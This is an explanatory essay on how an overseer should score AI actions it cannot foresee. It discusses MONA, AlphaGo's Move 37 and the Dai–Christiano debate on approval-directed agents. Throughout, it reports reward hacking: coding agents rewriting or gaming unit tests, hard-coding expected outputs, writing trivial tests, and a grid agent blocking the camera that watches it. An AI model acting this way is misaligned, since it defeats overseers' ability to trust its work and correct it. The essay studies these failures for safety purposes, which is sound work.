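# How an overseer should score AI actions whose consequences it cannot predict

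## The problem and four ways to score an action nobody can foresee

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and reward. The system, or agent, starts in some situation (a state), takes an action, arrives in a new state and acts again. It receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts it to take high-reward actions more often. The rules supply the rewards in a game, but in most other work they come from an overseer, which is a person, a group of people or another model that scores the agent's actions during training.

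An overseer can score an AI's action after seeing its results, or immediately, based on a prediction of how useful the action will be. The second kind of score is called a foresight-based reward, or approval. It appeals to AI safety researchers because an agent rewarded only for actions whose point a human can see has little incentive to learn schemes no human can follow. But a capable agent will eventually produce an action whose consequences the overseer cannot predict. The overseer still has to score it, and that score affects how safe the agent becomes and how far it can surpass what its teachers know.

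### How an action earns credit for what comes later

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning tunes the policy so that, at each step t, the agent maximises the expected value of

r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …

Here, s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. An opening move in chess brings no immediate reward, but if games that begin with it tend to end in wins, the sum gives it credit for those wins. This works even if nobody understands why the move helps, which is how such agents come to outplay their makers and also pick up behaviour their makers would reject.

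*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. Real systems already do this. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) lists findings that training on human feedback can raise people's approval of wrong answers, and that coding agents exploit or rewrite the unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) that decide their reward.

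The *MONA* paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward. Both appear in one of the paper's experiments. A language model receives a programming problem and first writes ten tests for it, which a second model rates for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they cover. The first model then writes the program and earns reward according to how many of its own tests the program passes. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it drifted towards writing correct but trivial tests, such as checking that an empty list gives zero, and then programs that did little more than pass them. This is a multi-step hack because neither the trivial tests nor the minimal program would earn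 the high total reward alone. The single-step hack in the same task is a program that recognises each test input and prints the expected answer. A reader can spot it from the program alone, which is roughly why Farquhar and colleagues regard single-step hacks as easier to catch.

### The MONA objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It cuts the long sum down to one step and adds the overseer's forecast to that step:

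π(s) = argmaxₐ [ rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a) ]

In state s, the policy π picks the action a with the largest total of rᴵ and rᴬ. The instantaneous reward, rᴵ, is for what the action achieves immediately, and it is often zero for intermediate steps. The approval, rᴬ, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Nothing that happens at later steps affects this total. Farquhar and colleagues prove, using a diagram of which quantities influence which, that an agent under this objective has an incentive to control only its present state and rewards, whereas an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control every later state and reward. The agent can still gain by making an action look better to the overseer than it is.

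In the test-writing experiment, both training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests not used in training.

How well such an agent can perform depends on the approval, rᴬ. If rᴬ equals the total reward that would follow an action if the agent acted optimally afterward, MONA produces an optimal policy. If it equals the total reward that would follow if a given expert took over after the action, MONA does at least as well as that expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove both results, and both assume the overseer can score every action correctly, including actions no expert would have thought of.

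The overseer's score must also remain a forecast. Suppose the overseer in the programming task waited until the program had run and then scored the tests by how well things had gone. Trivial tests would score well because they lead to perfect pass rates, so the overseer would be passing the later reward back to the earlier step. An overseer who watched every episode to the end and calculated scores as ordinary reinforcement learning does would recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval can draw on much other evidence, up to entire research projects, and Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways of building it by how much they depend on outcomes.

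In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, said that the usual training of chatbots on human feedback already resembles the method, since developers typically optimise one response at a time. An agent that works for hours is a harder case, because the overseer has to judge its approach before seeing whether it worked.

Replacing perfect approval with a learned substitute can make an agent worse at its intended task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) trained simple models to supply the approval in a small grid puzzle from the original paper, in which an agent can block the camera that watches it. The best run showed no hacking, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with perfect approval. The run lasted only 1,536 training steps, while the original used about a million, and Heath points out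 that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A low rate of hacking is therefore not enough to show that a scoring method is good.

### Three situations that look alike

"The overseer cannot tell" covers at least three situations, and they call for different scores.

Sometimes an action is new but its effects are predictable. For example, an agent may sort a list by a method that the overseer has never seen but could work through by hand in a few minutes. An overseer that marks this action down is penalising novelty alone. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) make a similar complaint in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They argue that methods that keep a language model close to its typical answers penalise all atypical answers equally, including those that are slightly unusual and better.

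Sometimes an action is familiar but its effects are still uncertain. An oil company that has drilled hundreds of exploratory wells knows roughly what share of them are dry, but it cannot work out by further thought whether the next one will be. In such cases the overseer has reliable odds, and the right score depends on how much risk the overseer is willing to bear.

An overseer may also be uncertain about what the agent will do next. A strong mathematician may be able to finish a half-written proof that a weak one cannot. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates two sources of error in models that score the individual steps of a solution. The first is the model's error in estimating the chance of success when the solver it learned from continues the work. The second is the change in that chance when a different solver continues.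 An overseer can therefore fully understand a step and still misjudge it because the agent has changed.

The most awkward case is when the overseer gives an action the wrong score and has no particular doubt about it. Farquhar and colleagues describe this problem for strategies that people cannot follow. Such a strategy may be good but never have occurred to a human, as with Move 37, the AlphaGo move that top players first took for a blunder. Or it may be bad and earn a high reward only because the reward was never designed for such unfamiliar situations. They warn against assuming that people can tell which case they are in, or even notice that the question has come up. Learned scorers have the same weakness. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* finds that its scorer can be unreliable on problems it has not seen, and more so when the problems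 come from a different dataset than its training data.

### Why the overseer cannot avoid giving a score

Suppose a familiar action F is worth 5 for certain, while an unfamiliar action N is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The mean value of N is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 27²) = √81 = 9.

An overseer who is unsure about N cannot stay neutral by withholding a score or giving a zero, because training compares actions with one another. Many algorithms subtract a baseline, often the average of recent scores, from each reward and reinforce only the actions that score above it. Suppose the agent currently chooses F and N equally often. If the overseer scores F at 5 and N at 7, the baseline is 6. N is one point above it and F one point below, so the agent shifts towards N. If the overseer instead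 gives N a zero, the baseline falls to 2.5. F is then 2.5 points above it and N 2.5 points below, so the agent shifts firmly away from N.

Leaving N out of the training data also has effects. If F alone sets the baseline, F's score equals the baseline, so the probabilities don't change and the agent keeps choosing N half the time, as it did before. If the baseline lags behind F's score, at 4, each choice of F is slightly reinforced. N's probability then falls even though nobody has scored N, because the probabilities must add up to one.

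Lindner uses this comparative aspect of training to explain to Filan why MONA should work. The early steps of a multi-step hack tend to look odd to a human. If the overseer scores the odd step lower than some ordinary alternative, training will not move towards it, even if the overseer doesn't detect the hack. Filan raised the problem of ties. If the rater in the programming task had cared only about correctness, trivial tests would have scored as well as thorough ones, and the outcome would have depended on which the model happened to try first. Lindner agreed that training would then exert no pressure either way. He thought the rater in the experiments probably had a slight preference for thorough tests, and said that the team had not run the version without it. The safety of the method therefore depends partly on small differences between scores, which an overseer who is guessing may struggle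 to get right.

### Four policies

Default pessimism means scoring an action lower the less certain the overseer is about its consequences. The simplest rule takes the mean estimated score and subtracts λ times the standard deviation, where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, discuss similar rules for language models, including subtracting a multiple of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and taking the lowest score from several reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers scores both for the agent's own uncertainty and for disagreement among three simulated human raters. Pessimism is attractive because the overseer does not have to understand the action, only to know how unsure it is. Hahami and colleagues note that the variance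 penalty helps only if the variance tracks real ignorance. Caution also does not always make an agent safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that the usual assumption, that an agent held closer to its starting behaviour will be safer once it goes on learning, can fail when reward hacking arises on unfamiliar inputs.

Abstention means that an overseer who is too uncertain about an action gives no training signal on it or passes the decision to someone else. That may be a more capable judge, an option Hahami and colleagues mention in passing, or a human who takes over from the agent. Using another judge gives a better score but takes more resources. If no other judge is available, abstention leaves N subject to the baseline's side effects. Abstention also requires a threshold for "too uncertain", which doesn't help when the overseer is wrong without knowing it.

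A justification requirement gives a high score to an unfamiliar action only if the agent supplies reasons or evidence that the overseer can check. For N, the agent would have to show that the −20 case can be ruled out, and the overseer could then score the action at 10. The policy suits the new-but-predictable action well, because the evidence exists and the overseer only has to look at it. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain itself before it receives approval, but warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. An agent rewarded for convincing explanations has an incentive to produce them whether or not they are true, so much depends on how well the overseer can check them.

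Deferring to outcomes means scoring an action by what happened after it, in the world or in a simulation, instead of by prediction. Over many trials, the outcomes of N would average 7, and the overseer would not have to predict anything. MONA's approval rules out this policy, and the example shows why. Suppose the bad case of N is a hack with a true value of −20 but a measured value of 10. The overseer then records 10 every time, so N gets a higher score than an honest forecast would give it.

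### Where the choice between F and N flips

F always scores 5, so everything turns on N.

| How the overseer scores N | Score of N | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7 | N |
| Mean minus 0.1 standard deviations | 6.1 | N |
| Mean minus 0.75 standard deviations | 0.25 | F |
| Worst case | −20 | F |
| Mean, if the bad case has probability 0.2 | 4 | F |

Under default pessimism N scores 7 − 9λ, which drops below 5 once λ exceeds 2/9, or about 0.22. That is a mild penalty for a working system. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) uses λ = 0.75 in a benchmark where the data cover one action poorly. With the smallest sample, the penalty cut the share of test situations in which the agent chose that action from 49.17% to 23.21%. With the largest, it cut the share from 2.02% to 0.10%. The penalty produced a gain at every sample size, but the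 gain shrank almost to nothing as the data grew. This could happen because the larger samples did not depend on the agent's choices. If an agent learns from its own actions and a low score has taught it to avoid N, it will collect no further evidence about N.

The penalty also treats a gamble and a gap in knowledge the same way. Suppose the agent takes N a hundred times, when taking F each time would have yielded a total of 500. The expected total from N is 700 whether N is a gamble with independent results or has a fixed effect that the overseer does not know. If N is a gamble, its total beats F's about 98% of the time. If its effect is fixed but unknown, the total is 1,000 with probability 0.9 and −2,000 with probability 0.1. The standard deviation of the average result over the hundred uses is 0.9 for the gamble but 9 for the unknown effect, so an overseer who subtracts 9λ on every use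 penalizes the gamble too heavily.

The estimate of 0.1 for the probability of the bad case may also be too low. If that probability is p, the mean of N is 10 − 30p, so N scores below F when p exceeds 1/6. An agent under training searches for actions that score well, and overseer mistakes may account for a much larger share of high-scoring unfamiliar actions than of unfamiliar actions in general. Yu and colleagues show this effect with a simple form of search, in which a language model writes many answers and a reward model selects the one it scores highest. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose among 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. More search produced stranger answers that the reward model overrated. An overseer who fixed p at 0.1 before the search began would keep scoring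 N at 7 even after its true mean had fallen below 5.

An overseer who has never thought of the −20 case is even worse off. It scores N at 10 with a standard deviation of zero, so N wins under the pessimistic rule for every λ. The penalty has to come from something other than the overseer's own doubt. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treat its errors on a new answer as a sign that the answer is unusual. With a penalty based on those errors, accuracy on the mathematics problems was still 81.1% at 512 answers. On the hard reasoning tasks, which were unlike anything the small network had trained on, accuracy fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, which was a smaller loss than before but still large. This kind of penalty could just as easily lower the score of the unusual sorting method, which the overseer could have checked by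 reading it.

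## A good move that experts did not expect: AlphaGo's Move 37

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and try to surround more of it than their opponent. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in four of five games. Its 37th move in the second game became the usual example of a machine finding something good that no expert would have tried. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would probably have kept AlphaGo from learning the move. When Lindner brought up the example in his interview with Filan, Filan doubted that it fitted, because strong players seemed to understand the move once they saw it.

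### The move and the reactions to it

AlphaGo, playing black, moved away from a group of stones on the lower half of the board and placed a stone just beneath a single white one on the upper right side. A player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human would choose the move. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

AlphaGo could produce this figure because it had first learned how humans play. Google DeepMind says the program started with thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. One of its networks proposes moves and another predicts the winner. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey reasons that the move's estimated value must have been very high to outweigh such a low human probability. The one-in-ten-thousand figure therefore measures how rarely an expert would play the move, but it doesn't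 measure what an expert would think of the move once it was played, which is what matters for an overseer.

Accounts of that reaction disagree. The *Wired* report quoted by Snell (2016), in *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, says the commentators could not begin to evaluate the move. According to Quartz's *It's not a human move*, some people thought it must be a glitch. But RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion* calls its cleverness "immediately apparent". The first two are better evidence of what people thought at the time, because they date from the days of the match, while RealKM's article is a retelling by someone who knew the result.

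Filan relies on the video of the game. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo moved, and when he came back he thought hard about the move rather than treating it as a mistake. The commentators found it unusual but, in Filan's view, more or less understood the idea once they saw it. Lee's long pause is weak evidence that he respected the move, because a player may also think for a long time about a move he cannot make sense of.

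### Devising a move and recognising one

Farquhar and colleagues write that Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised humans. Filan objects that surprise is the wrong test. Under MONA, the overseer only has to score a move after the agent proposes it, not come up with it. The agent can therefore learn from approval an action that its overseer would never have devised, but only if the overseer can recognise the action as good when shown it.

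Filan puts Move 37 in the recognisable group, at least for top players of 2016. He finds better examples of the other group in the opening, where computers overturned much of what players thought they knew. A computer's opening move looks bad because the human sees an obvious reply. The computer answers that reply with something the human had not considered, and after a couple more such exchanges the human realises that the first move was better than it looked. Filan estimates that looking ahead about ten moves is often enough to see this, in a game that typically lasts about 200.

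However, the computer supplied the surprising replies. Suppose each player has three plausible choices at every turn. An overseer looking ten moves past the proposed one would face 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, and might still leave out the continuation that makes the move work. If the agent states its own five replies in advance, the overseer only has to check the opponent's choices, which gives 3⁵ = 243 sequences. This kind of look-ahead is closer to requiring the agent to justify its move than to having the overseer think harder.

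Lindner deferred to Filan on Go but doubted that a human expert would have rated Move 37 highly, since it was so different from human play. Filan shared that doubt about a 5-dan amateur (a good club player, far below professional level) but thought a top professional might have rated it highly. Lindner then suggested that a team of experts could debate the move before scoring it. He accepted that the agent would still miss some exceptionally good moves, but his main claim was that it could become significantly superhuman without them, because people are much better at judging moves than at inventing them. He expects the same in research, where he often sees a proposal he would not have thought of and knows at once that someone should do it. We can check whether his experience is typical by looking at how expert reviewers score novel proposals.

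However, recognising that a move is reasonable is not enough, because training compares actions. Filan himself says the onlookers did not think Move 37 was a blunder, but they did not see why it was the best move and remained somewhat sceptical. Suppose a conventional move gives a 50% chance of winning and Move 37 gives 55%. If an overseer takes Move 37 seriously but estimates its chance at 48%, the error is only seven percentage points, yet the agent will learn the conventional move. Remarks about Move 37's beauty or strangeness therefore can't settle whether MONA could have produced it. We would need professionals' estimates of the chance of winning with Move 37 and with the best ordinary alternative, made before they knew who won.

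In game 4, AlphaGo made a plain mistake at move 79, right after Lee's brilliant 78th move. An early AlphaGo move in game 5 was harder to classify. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) notes that it looked like a mistake but "could have been a creative and effective new move". The move's quality was still in doubt after AlphaGo had won the game.

Trusting the machine's judgment is useless as a scoring rule during training, because an overseer who approves whatever the agent proposes gives it no information about which proposals are better. A passage from the Future of Life Institute compares spotting AlphaGo's mistakes with seeing an exploitable pattern in stock prices by eye, and recommends a strong presumption that the human critic is wrong. That may be sound advice for a spectator, even though AlphaGo did make a mistake at move 79.

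If the overseer cannot recognise that Move 37 is good, an agent will not learn to play it under either default pessimism or abstention. An agent that starts from human play chooses the move about once in ten thousand times, and if the overseer gives no signal, nothing raises that rate. Declining to score such a rare move therefore has nearly the same effect as rejecting it, and the agent goes on copying familiar play. Passing the decision to stronger players, as Lindner proposes, avoids this only if they can recognise that the move is good.

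### How approval can take an agent beyond imitation

Lindner's optimism has a mathematical basis in the guarantee that MONA does at least as well as the expert behind its approval. The proof is in Appendix C.2 of the MONA paper. Let π be an expert's way of playing. Write V(s) for the expert's average result when playing on from position s, and Q(s, a) for the average result when the agent makes move a and the expert then takes over. Farquhar and colleagues set the approval for a move equal to the expected V of the position it leads to. Adding the instantaneous reward gives exactly Q(s, a), so the MONA agent picks the move with the highest Q. The expert's own move is one of the candidates, hence

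V(s) = Q(s, π(s)) ≤ maxₐ Q(s, a)

Letting the agent choose the first move and the expert all the rest therefore cannot lower the expected result. The same reasoning applies when the agent also chooses the second move, then the third, and so on until it plays the whole game. The agent is therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as the expert in expectation. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as one step of improvement over the expert, where perfect imitation gives zero steps.

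An agent can become much stronger than the expert it learns from without ever finding a move like Move 37. Against a fixed opponent, the agent's total advantage over the expert is the sum of its advantages on each move, measured as Q for the agent's move minus V. If the agent finds a move half a percentage point better than the expert's 60 times in a game, its chance of winning rises by 30 points, say from 50% to 80%.

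Small errors add up in the same way. If the overseer's estimates of Q can be off by as much as ε, the agent may choose a move overrated by ε over an expert move underrated by ε, and lose up to 2ε. Each player makes roughly 100 moves in a 200-move game, so an error of half a percentage point per estimate could in the worst case add up to a loss of 100 points, and the guarantee would then rule nothing out. Typical errors would partly cancel, but the agent's search for high scores favours moves that the overseer has overrated.

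The proof also assumes that the agent finds the best-scoring move. This is feasible in Go, where there are at most 361 points to try. But an agent that learns only from the actions it samples may never try the right one. If it had a one in ten thousand chance of sampling Move 37 each time it visited the position, it would have about a 90% chance of never trying the move in 1,000 visits. When actions are paragraphs or programs, there are too many alternatives for the overseer to go through one by one.

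The definition of Q also makes a more awkward assumption, that the *expert* will play the moves that follow. Some moves are good only for a player who knows how to follow them up. Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017) reports that professionals had begun to copy one of AlphaGo's openings, the three-three invasion, without fully understanding why it worked. Nobody was yet winning consistently with it, perhaps because people did not know how best to continue. Suppose such a move wins 60% of the time when AlphaGo plays on and 45% when the expert does, against 50% for an ordinary move. An expert with perfect self-knowledge would score it at 45%, so the agent would not play it. The theorem still holds, since the agent is no worse than the expert, but the agent misses a good move even though the expert made no error of judgement.

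Developers could let the agent optimise over ten moves and use approval only for consequences beyond that, so that the agent finds the follow-up itself. This would also allow reward hacks up to ten moves long. A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead earns the maximum reward of 91, while an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91 because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly at the third.

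The other remedy is to improve the expert. If people learn the follow-up moves, their V rises for the positions concerned, and the AI can learn moves that approval would once have discouraged. Something like this began during the match, when players started rethinking moves they had regarded as bad, as one commentator noted.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether top players can learn such ideas from a machine. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess on its own, without seeing any human games. Still, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be found in its trained network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players did not already have.

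For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with several worse ones it had explored, and searched for a pattern in the network's internal activity that was consistently stronger or weaker along the preferred line. Each such pattern was a candidate concept. They then tested whether example positions could teach the concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that did not yet know it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe them better than patterns from human games. Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters.

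Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part. Each first solved four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
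|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the published changes imply at least 0.3 if the 13 concepts count as independent observations. The gain would still be above zero, but less clearly. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and concede that the training may only have primed the players to look for stranger moves. Having other grandmasters study unrelated AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate that effect from learning the concepts, but Schut and colleagues made this comparison only for the neural network pupil.

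The puzzles tested whether players could *find* AlphaZero's move, but an overseer has to recognize a good move when shown one. The players' comments give some evidence about that. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further along the diagonal to provoke a pawn advance, then brought it back to that square. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king, and a queen sacrifice some moves later worked only because of it. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster called the detour clever and correctly explained what it achieved. This is what we would expect from Filan's account, in which an expert who missed a move can see its point after a few moves of continuation.

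Other comments support the opposite conclusion. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier version of the study, observe that grandmasters in the final round often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose a different one. They had thought of the move but ranked it too low. In one such puzzle, AlphaZero advanced a pawn while behind in material. The grandmaster considered the advance but rejected it because Black had a rook move that kept the extra material. AlphaZero's line continued for several more moves, to a position where that rook was badly placed. An overseer who scored the advance as the grandmaster did would have trained the agent away from the better move.

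So the study gives some evidence that the best players in the world can be helped to judge unfamiliar moves when the concepts are selected for being teachable and the players can see the machine's own continuation. It provides little information about the candidates that the filters removed.

### Filan's proposed experiment

Filan asked Lindner for an experiment that would replace much of this argument with a measurement. Researchers would train a Go agent in the style of AlphaGo, but take the approval from a 5-dan amateur's value function, meaning that player's estimate of who is winning in any position. They would then see how far the agent surpasses the amateur. A Go program of about that strength could supply the scores, so no human would need to sit through the training. In a variant, the program could read some moves ahead before scoring. Lindner liked the idea and noted that open-source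 versions of AlphaGo exist. Filan warned that training would take a lot of computing power, which volunteers might donate. At the time of the interview, in June 2025, the experiment was still a suggestion for a graduate student to take up.

The proposal does not specify whether the value function should be the amateur's opinion of a position or the amateur's actual rate of winning from it, which the experimenter could measure by having the amateur-level program play many games to the end. The theorem covers only the win rate. Training one agent on each would let the experimenter measure two losses from approval separately. The gap between the agent trained on win rates and a full-strength Go program would measure what is lost by looking only one step beyond the amateur, and the gap between the two trained agents would measure what is lost through the amateur's misjudgements. Counting the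 strong moves each agent learns that a human would be very unlikely to play would also be useful, since an agent could gain a great deal of strength from small improvements without ever playing anything like Move 37.

### What a game with a perfect score leaves out

Even a clear success in Go would not carry over directly to other tasks, because Go's reward is perfectly specified. The rules determine who has won, so a program cannot win by merely making its position look good. Farquhar and colleagues give this as the reason Move 37 turned out to be a good move. In a less well-defined task, an equally baffling success could have been a reward hack.

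This makes Move 37 a one-sided example. AlphaGo learned by deferring to outcomes, which did not make it less safe. Any scoring policy that marked the move down would have made AlphaGo weaker without protecting against reward hacking. This is the clearest case of the worry that low default scores make an agent uncompetitive. In the test-writing task, by contrast, the odd first step was the start of a hack, and an overseer who gave it the benefit of the doubt would have trained the agent to cheat.

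In Go, the argument about the move could also be settled afterwards. Filan notes that modern Go programs, which are much stronger than AlphaGo, rate Move 37 as correct and some of AlphaGo's other strange moves as mistakes. Their ratings can be trusted because these programs also learned from a score that cannot be misleading. A research group that approved an unfamiliar plan from its AI system, and saw results that looked good, would have no such reliable way to check whether the plan had worked or had only produced the appearance of success.

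## Low approval for whatever the overseer does not understand: the exchange between Wei Dai and Paul Christiano

A research group that cannot check an unfamiliar plan could refuse to reward it. Lindner told Filan that MONA works this way by default. Several years before MONA, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested a similar rule to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in the comments under one of Christiano's posts on designing rewards. Christiano thought the rule would exclude too much useful behaviour, and that the obvious way of relaxing it would be unsafe.

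### Approval-directed agents

Dai had in mind the approval-directed agent, a design Christiano had proposed earlier. In Christiano's description, a human called Hugh oversees an AI agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating.

Christiano acknowledges a drawback: Arthur will not take an action whose consequences Hugh would welcome but cannot foresee, though an optimal agent might. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves are better. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. Hugh's ability here means his ability to judge actions, not to think of them.

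In return, mistakes should do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will behave half-heartedly, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from him. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence goes to waste. Christiano calls this a serious problem but says people can fix it by trial and error.

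The design can also reduce to obedience. If Hugh rates his favourite action 1 and everything else 0, and Arthur can predict those ratings exactly, Arthur does what Hugh would have told it to do. When Arthur is less sure of Hugh's view, such ratings can be dangerous. Christiano imagines Arthur deciding whether to drive over a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, while believing that Hugh knows whether it will. Crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead rated a safe crossing at 1, a detour at 0.9 and a collapse at −100, crossing would have an expected rating of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and Arthur would take the detour. An overseer who is told to rate something "low" therefore also has to decide how low.

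### Two versions of Dai's rule

Dai asked why an overseer should not just give a low rating to any action whose rationale it cannot understand. He accepted that this would limit the agent to the overseer's level, but thought that amplification would raise that level later. Amplification is Christiano's method for building a stronger overseer, typically by letting a human use the current AI model to answer questions they could not answer alone. Developers then train a new model on the results and repeat the process. Dai also suggested requiring the agent to explain its action.

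Dai and Christiano took some time to realise that they were discussing different schemes. Dai assumed, as in the approval-directed design, that the overseer gives a high rating only when it can itself anticipate good consequences. Christiano, as he eventually said, was sometimes objecting to that strict rule and sometimes to a relaxed version, in which a good track record can stand in for understanding. He objects that the strict rule makes the agent uncompetitive, meaning less useful than one trained without the restriction, and that the relaxed rule lets unsafe behaviour back in. A further objection to both rules is that nobody can say exactly which actions the overseer "understands".

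### What the strict rule gives up

Christiano considers an action X that has good consequences for reasons that are very hard to work out. He finds it plausible that people rely heavily on regularities of this kind when they act intelligently. An agent trained under the strict rule would never take X. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives the example of an AI that recommends a particle accelerator design and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. Its overseers can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse, he says, they end up "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

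Dai's answer was amplification, but Christiano replied that it might not help in time. By the time the overseer understands action X, the agent will be able to find a more sophisticated action Y that the overseer won't understand.

A numerical example shows how much this reply proves. Suppose that after n rounds of amplification the overseer can understand actions up to difficulty 2ⁿ, while the agent can find actions up to difficulty 3 × 2ⁿ. The agent can find an action of difficulty 20 in round 3, when its limit is 24. The overseer can't understand that action until round 5, when its own limit is 32 and the agent's is 96. The agent therefore gets to use the action after a delay of two rounds, but in every round there are actions of difficulty between 2ⁿ and 3 × 2ⁿ that it can find and may not use.

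"Permanently" is therefore accurate for the most advanced actions at any given time, but too strong for any particular action, which should eventually become available as long as amplification keeps pace with the agent. A delay of two rounds might be acceptable if a round takes a month, but disastrous if a round takes years and competitors don't wait. If the agent's reach tripled each round while the overseer's only doubled, harder actions would take longer and longer to become available.

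How often good actions have reasons this hard to find is an empirical question. Dai asked for an example of why the strict rule would be uncompetitive, but the accelerator example is hypothetical. Computers' opening moves in Go are a real example, though such actions may be more common in a game with unambiguous scoring than in ordinary work. Farquhar and colleagues accept the loss for MONA and consider the trade worthwhile.

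Dai also wondered why Christiano wanted reinforcement learning, since the agent could learn by imitation if an amplified overseer can already perform at the level the developers want. Another participant answered that when computing power is limited, finding an action the overseer approves of may be much easier than reproducing what the overseer would do. Christiano agreed, and said he could not see how imitation would be competitive unless reinforcement learning added nothing. So even the strict rule is looser than imitation, because the overseer only has to recognise a good action.

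### Which actions does the overseer understand?

Christiano doubted that "only accept actions that we understand" has a clear meaning. Any action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't, and the overseer can never rule out consequences that have not occurred to it. Taken literally, the rule rejects every action, and because training compares actions, the agent learns nothing if they are all rejected equally. The overseer may also make the opposite mistake and fail to mark down an unacceptable action because it does not understand what makes the action unacceptable.

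Dai had already loosened the rule a little by saying that the overseer "understands" an action if it can see that the action is good, even when it cannot articulate a reason. This allows for a doctor's well-founded hunch, but the difficulty is now in deciding what counts as "seeing" that an action is good.

Christiano's post on reward design has a more helpful idea, although he offers it for a different purpose. He suggests that overseers should compare two actions directly instead of estimating the value of each. If an overseer measured the effect of a cup of coffee on Alice by predicting her happiness a year later with and without it, then subtracting, the errors in the two predictions would be much larger than the effect of the coffee. A direct comparison can ignore the rest of Alice's year, which is much the same in both cases.

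The same trick can work for default pessimism. Suppose two accelerator designs share a large unknown with a standard deviation of 20, and each also has its own smaller unknown with a standard deviation of 3. The value of either design has a standard deviation of √(20² + 3²) ≈ 20.2, but the difference between them has a standard deviation of only √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2, because the shared unknown cancels. An overseer that penalises uncertainty about the *difference* from a familiar alternative no longer has to reject everything, because it marks an action down only for the uncertainty that the action adds. It still has to choose how much extra uncertainty is too much, and its calculation still leaves out consequences it hasn't thought of.

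### Informed oversight

Christiano thinks the overseer should be able to figure out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is, a problem he calls informed oversight. This does not require perfect foresight. He thinks a reward function may be good enough if, whenever two outcomes earn the same expected reward, the agent cannot predict which one people would prefer. The agent then could not knowingly choose the worse outcome for the same reward.

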